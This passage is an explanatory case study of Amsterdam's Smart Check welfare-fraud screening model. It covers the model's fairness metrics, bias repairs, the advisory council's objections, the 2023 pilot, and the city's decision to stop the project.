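The city of Amsterdam tried many of the invented bank's safeguards on a real system. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city consulted benefit recipients, tested the model for bias, brought in outside reviewers and ran a limited trial before abandoning the project in November 2023. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the model with the city's cooperation and published their findings in 2025.

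### What the city wanted to build

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and passes it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city hoped a model would send fewer people to investigators, and that more of those it sent would have real errors in their applications. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains. In one document, the city projected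 savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

Officials knew how badly such projects could go. An algorithm had played a major role in a national scandal in which the Dutch state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefits fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021.

For Smart Check, Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each piece of information added to a score. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for its own developers, warns that leaving out sensitive features often does not remove bias, since other features may be linked to the sensitive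 ones.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' methodology article, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes several weaknesses in these records. Any prejudice in the old investigations could pass into the model, and the city admitted that its staff's labels were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

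### The measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports compared four ways of measuring whether the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants alike.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
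| False positive rate: wrongly flagged people as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, and non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other three measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

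Equal false positive shares can still be unfair to people who have done nothing wrong. The figures in the table imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of each group, it would have passed the city's test but flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch ones. This difference nearly disappears when few applications in either group need investigating, as in ordinary use. The city's measure is also easier to calculate, because staff need to follow up only the flagged applications. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also have to investigate people whom nobody suspected.

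### What the Participation Council objected to

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat features such as year of birth as signs of risk. The council also found it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small number of irregular applications. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

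The developers removed age and some other features, took more care over personal data and carried on. Openresearch.amsterdam says that participation played a "crucial role" in development, and the council did change the model. But the council had asked that there be no model at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. If he was right, the city could have learned this in 2019 by asking them whether to build such a model, before it had a design to defend.

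In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. This roughly fits the city's own figures, since caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of applications and more than half of investigations found nothing. The city can reply that the model added little intrusion, because caseworkers already read every application and the model used information on housing, income and assets that the city already held. But the model introduced a judgement of each applicant based on other people's records, and the council's worry about fundamental rights does not depend on how many new facts the city collects.

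### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city tried the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

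The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

To repair the model, the developers changed the weight of each training case. If 40 of 100 Western applicants in the records needed investigating, and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants did, a common method would count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83. It would reverse these weights for the applicants who needed no investigation. After weighting, half the cases in each group need investigating, so a feature that predicted this need only because it was linked to nationality is no longer useful to the model. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, though its numbers may have differed.

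On the test applications, the repair almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the repair did not help men, and the gap in false discovery rates grew. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the repair widened that difference. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and only the journalists' analysis revealed it.

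Accepting these results requires some trust in the city. Privacy law prevented it from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and officials ran them and sent back totals. The city could not exactly reproduce its earlier division of the data, and its new figures for the repaired model differed slightly from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

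### The outside reviews

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and published a description of it in a national register of algorithms.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, opposed it, arguing that the repair could balance nationalities overall and still leave migrant women worse off. For example, a model could wrongly flag 15 per cent of Dutch men and migrant women but only 5 per cent of Dutch women and migrant men. If the four groups are the same size, the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of each sex and 10 per cent of each nationality group, yet migrant women are three times as likely as Dutch women to face a needless investigation. The totals the city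 later gave the journalists covered one characteristic at a time, so they cannot rule out such a gap.

De Zwart also questioned whether a city should judge people by data on past behaviour at all. In November 2023 he advised the city to end the project, because it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The elected city council had learned of Smart Check only in March of that year. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt officials were informing councillors rather than asking them to decide.

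### The live pilot

The city ran the pilot for several months between April and August 2023 (sources disagree on the exact dates). The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time the people it flagged could be investigated. An employee first checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, and other staff then investigated and made the final decision.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Repaired model in tests | Repaired model in the pilot |
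|---|---|---|---|---|
| More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| More often wrongly flagged, by sex | Women | Men | Men | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the model was therefore biased in the same direction as the caseworkers. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation.

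Openresearch.amsterdam reports instead that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of false positives can hardly both be right if they use the same baseline, because more investigations with about the same success rate mean more people wrongly investigated. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published their data and code, but even their comparison with caseworkers is uncertain. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, whereas the Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison is with caseworkers' results from an earlier period and different applicants.

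The extra investigations probably happened because the model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports thinks this cut-off was too low because errors were much more common in the training data than in real life. Suppose half of the training cases needed investigating but only 7 per cent of ordinary applications do, and the two sets are otherwise alike. A score that meant a 56 per cent chance of a problem in training would then mean about a 9 per cent chance in use. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

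The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since the test, a case of drift, or the investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. It could also be chance. In a hypothetical pilot with 800 men and 800 women, the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, which is 22 per cent more. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a gap, the city would need about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had. De Koning's team asked for about 12 more months, a reasonable request by this estimate. If the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of people, though, 1,600 applications could have been enough.

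In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and it could not. The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What each safeguard could do

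| Safeguard | What it caught | What it missed or could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | Year of birth and other doubtful features | Whether to build the model, on which it could only advise |
| Bias tests before launch | The first model's bias, and the caseworkers' | Parents, and how the model would behave in use |
| Deloitte and the privacy bodies | Nothing that led them to withhold approval | The problems that appeared in the pilot |
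| De Zwart's advice | Possible unfairness to combined groups | Whether that unfairness existed, which needed more data |
| Algorithm register | Nothing, but it told the public about the plan | The failure itself |
| Live pilot | Too many investigations and signs of a new bias | Whether that bias was real, and whether the aim was legitimate |
| Journalists' audit | The disadvantage to parents | Harm during the pilot, which was over before they published |

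The Algorithm Register is a small example of how a safeguard can go out of date. Its *Researchworthiness* entry, last edited in September 2025, marks Smart Check as "out of use" but still describes the model as fairer and more effective than the staff, which is what the city believed before the pilot.

Testing could not have answered the council's main question. If the pilot had found equal error rates and better selection, the city would have had a good case that the model worked, but the council could still have objected that scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The pilot's failure also does not prove the council right about the purpose, because someone who thinks the purpose legitimate could respond to the same results by recommending a higher cut-off and a longer trial. The pilot is mostly relevant to the objection about discrimination, but the signs of bias concerned sex and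 nationality, while the council had singled out age.

### Did oversight work?

The Pulitzer Center story discusses a favourable reading, in which the city tried an idea on a limited scale, found that it did not work and stopped before it could harm many people. Officials did what critics of AI projects often ask for, and they stopped despite the money they had spent and a team that wanted to continue.

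Even so, the city would be unwise to rely on the same kind of decision next time, because it depended on one alderman applying a condition that probably no system could meet and that the caseworkers would have failed too. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that algorithmic discrimination is almost impossible to prevent completely, and that people can only really establish it after it has happened. Fixing a threshold and sample size in advance, as in the bank's monitoring, would have given the team a fair test and made it harder for a less cautious alderman to explain away bad results.

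On the other reading, oversight came too late because the city never opened up for debate whether it should score welfare applicants at all. The dates support this. A year before the pilot, the Participation Council asked the city to stop, and the elected councillors heard about the project when it was nearly ready. IJmker wanted a political debate about when profiling is justified, and wondered what else the money could have paid for. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

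Stopping in March 2022 would also have had a drawback, because the city had not yet compared its caseworkers with the model and might never have measured their bias, though it could have done so without building a model. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

The case is good evidence that a project can follow most of the standard advice and still fail in use. It does not establish that every welfare model will be unfair, since this was one model in one city and nobody knows why its bias changed direction. The effect of the consultations is also unknown, because no comparable city built the same model without them. Amsterdam was unusually open, and a similar failure in a more secretive city might never become public.

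Caseworkers now select the applications again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a choice to use a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

Amsterdam has abolished its Participation Council. The official decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) gives a new advisory council up to twelve seats and reserves at least six for welfare clients or people from organisations that represent them.
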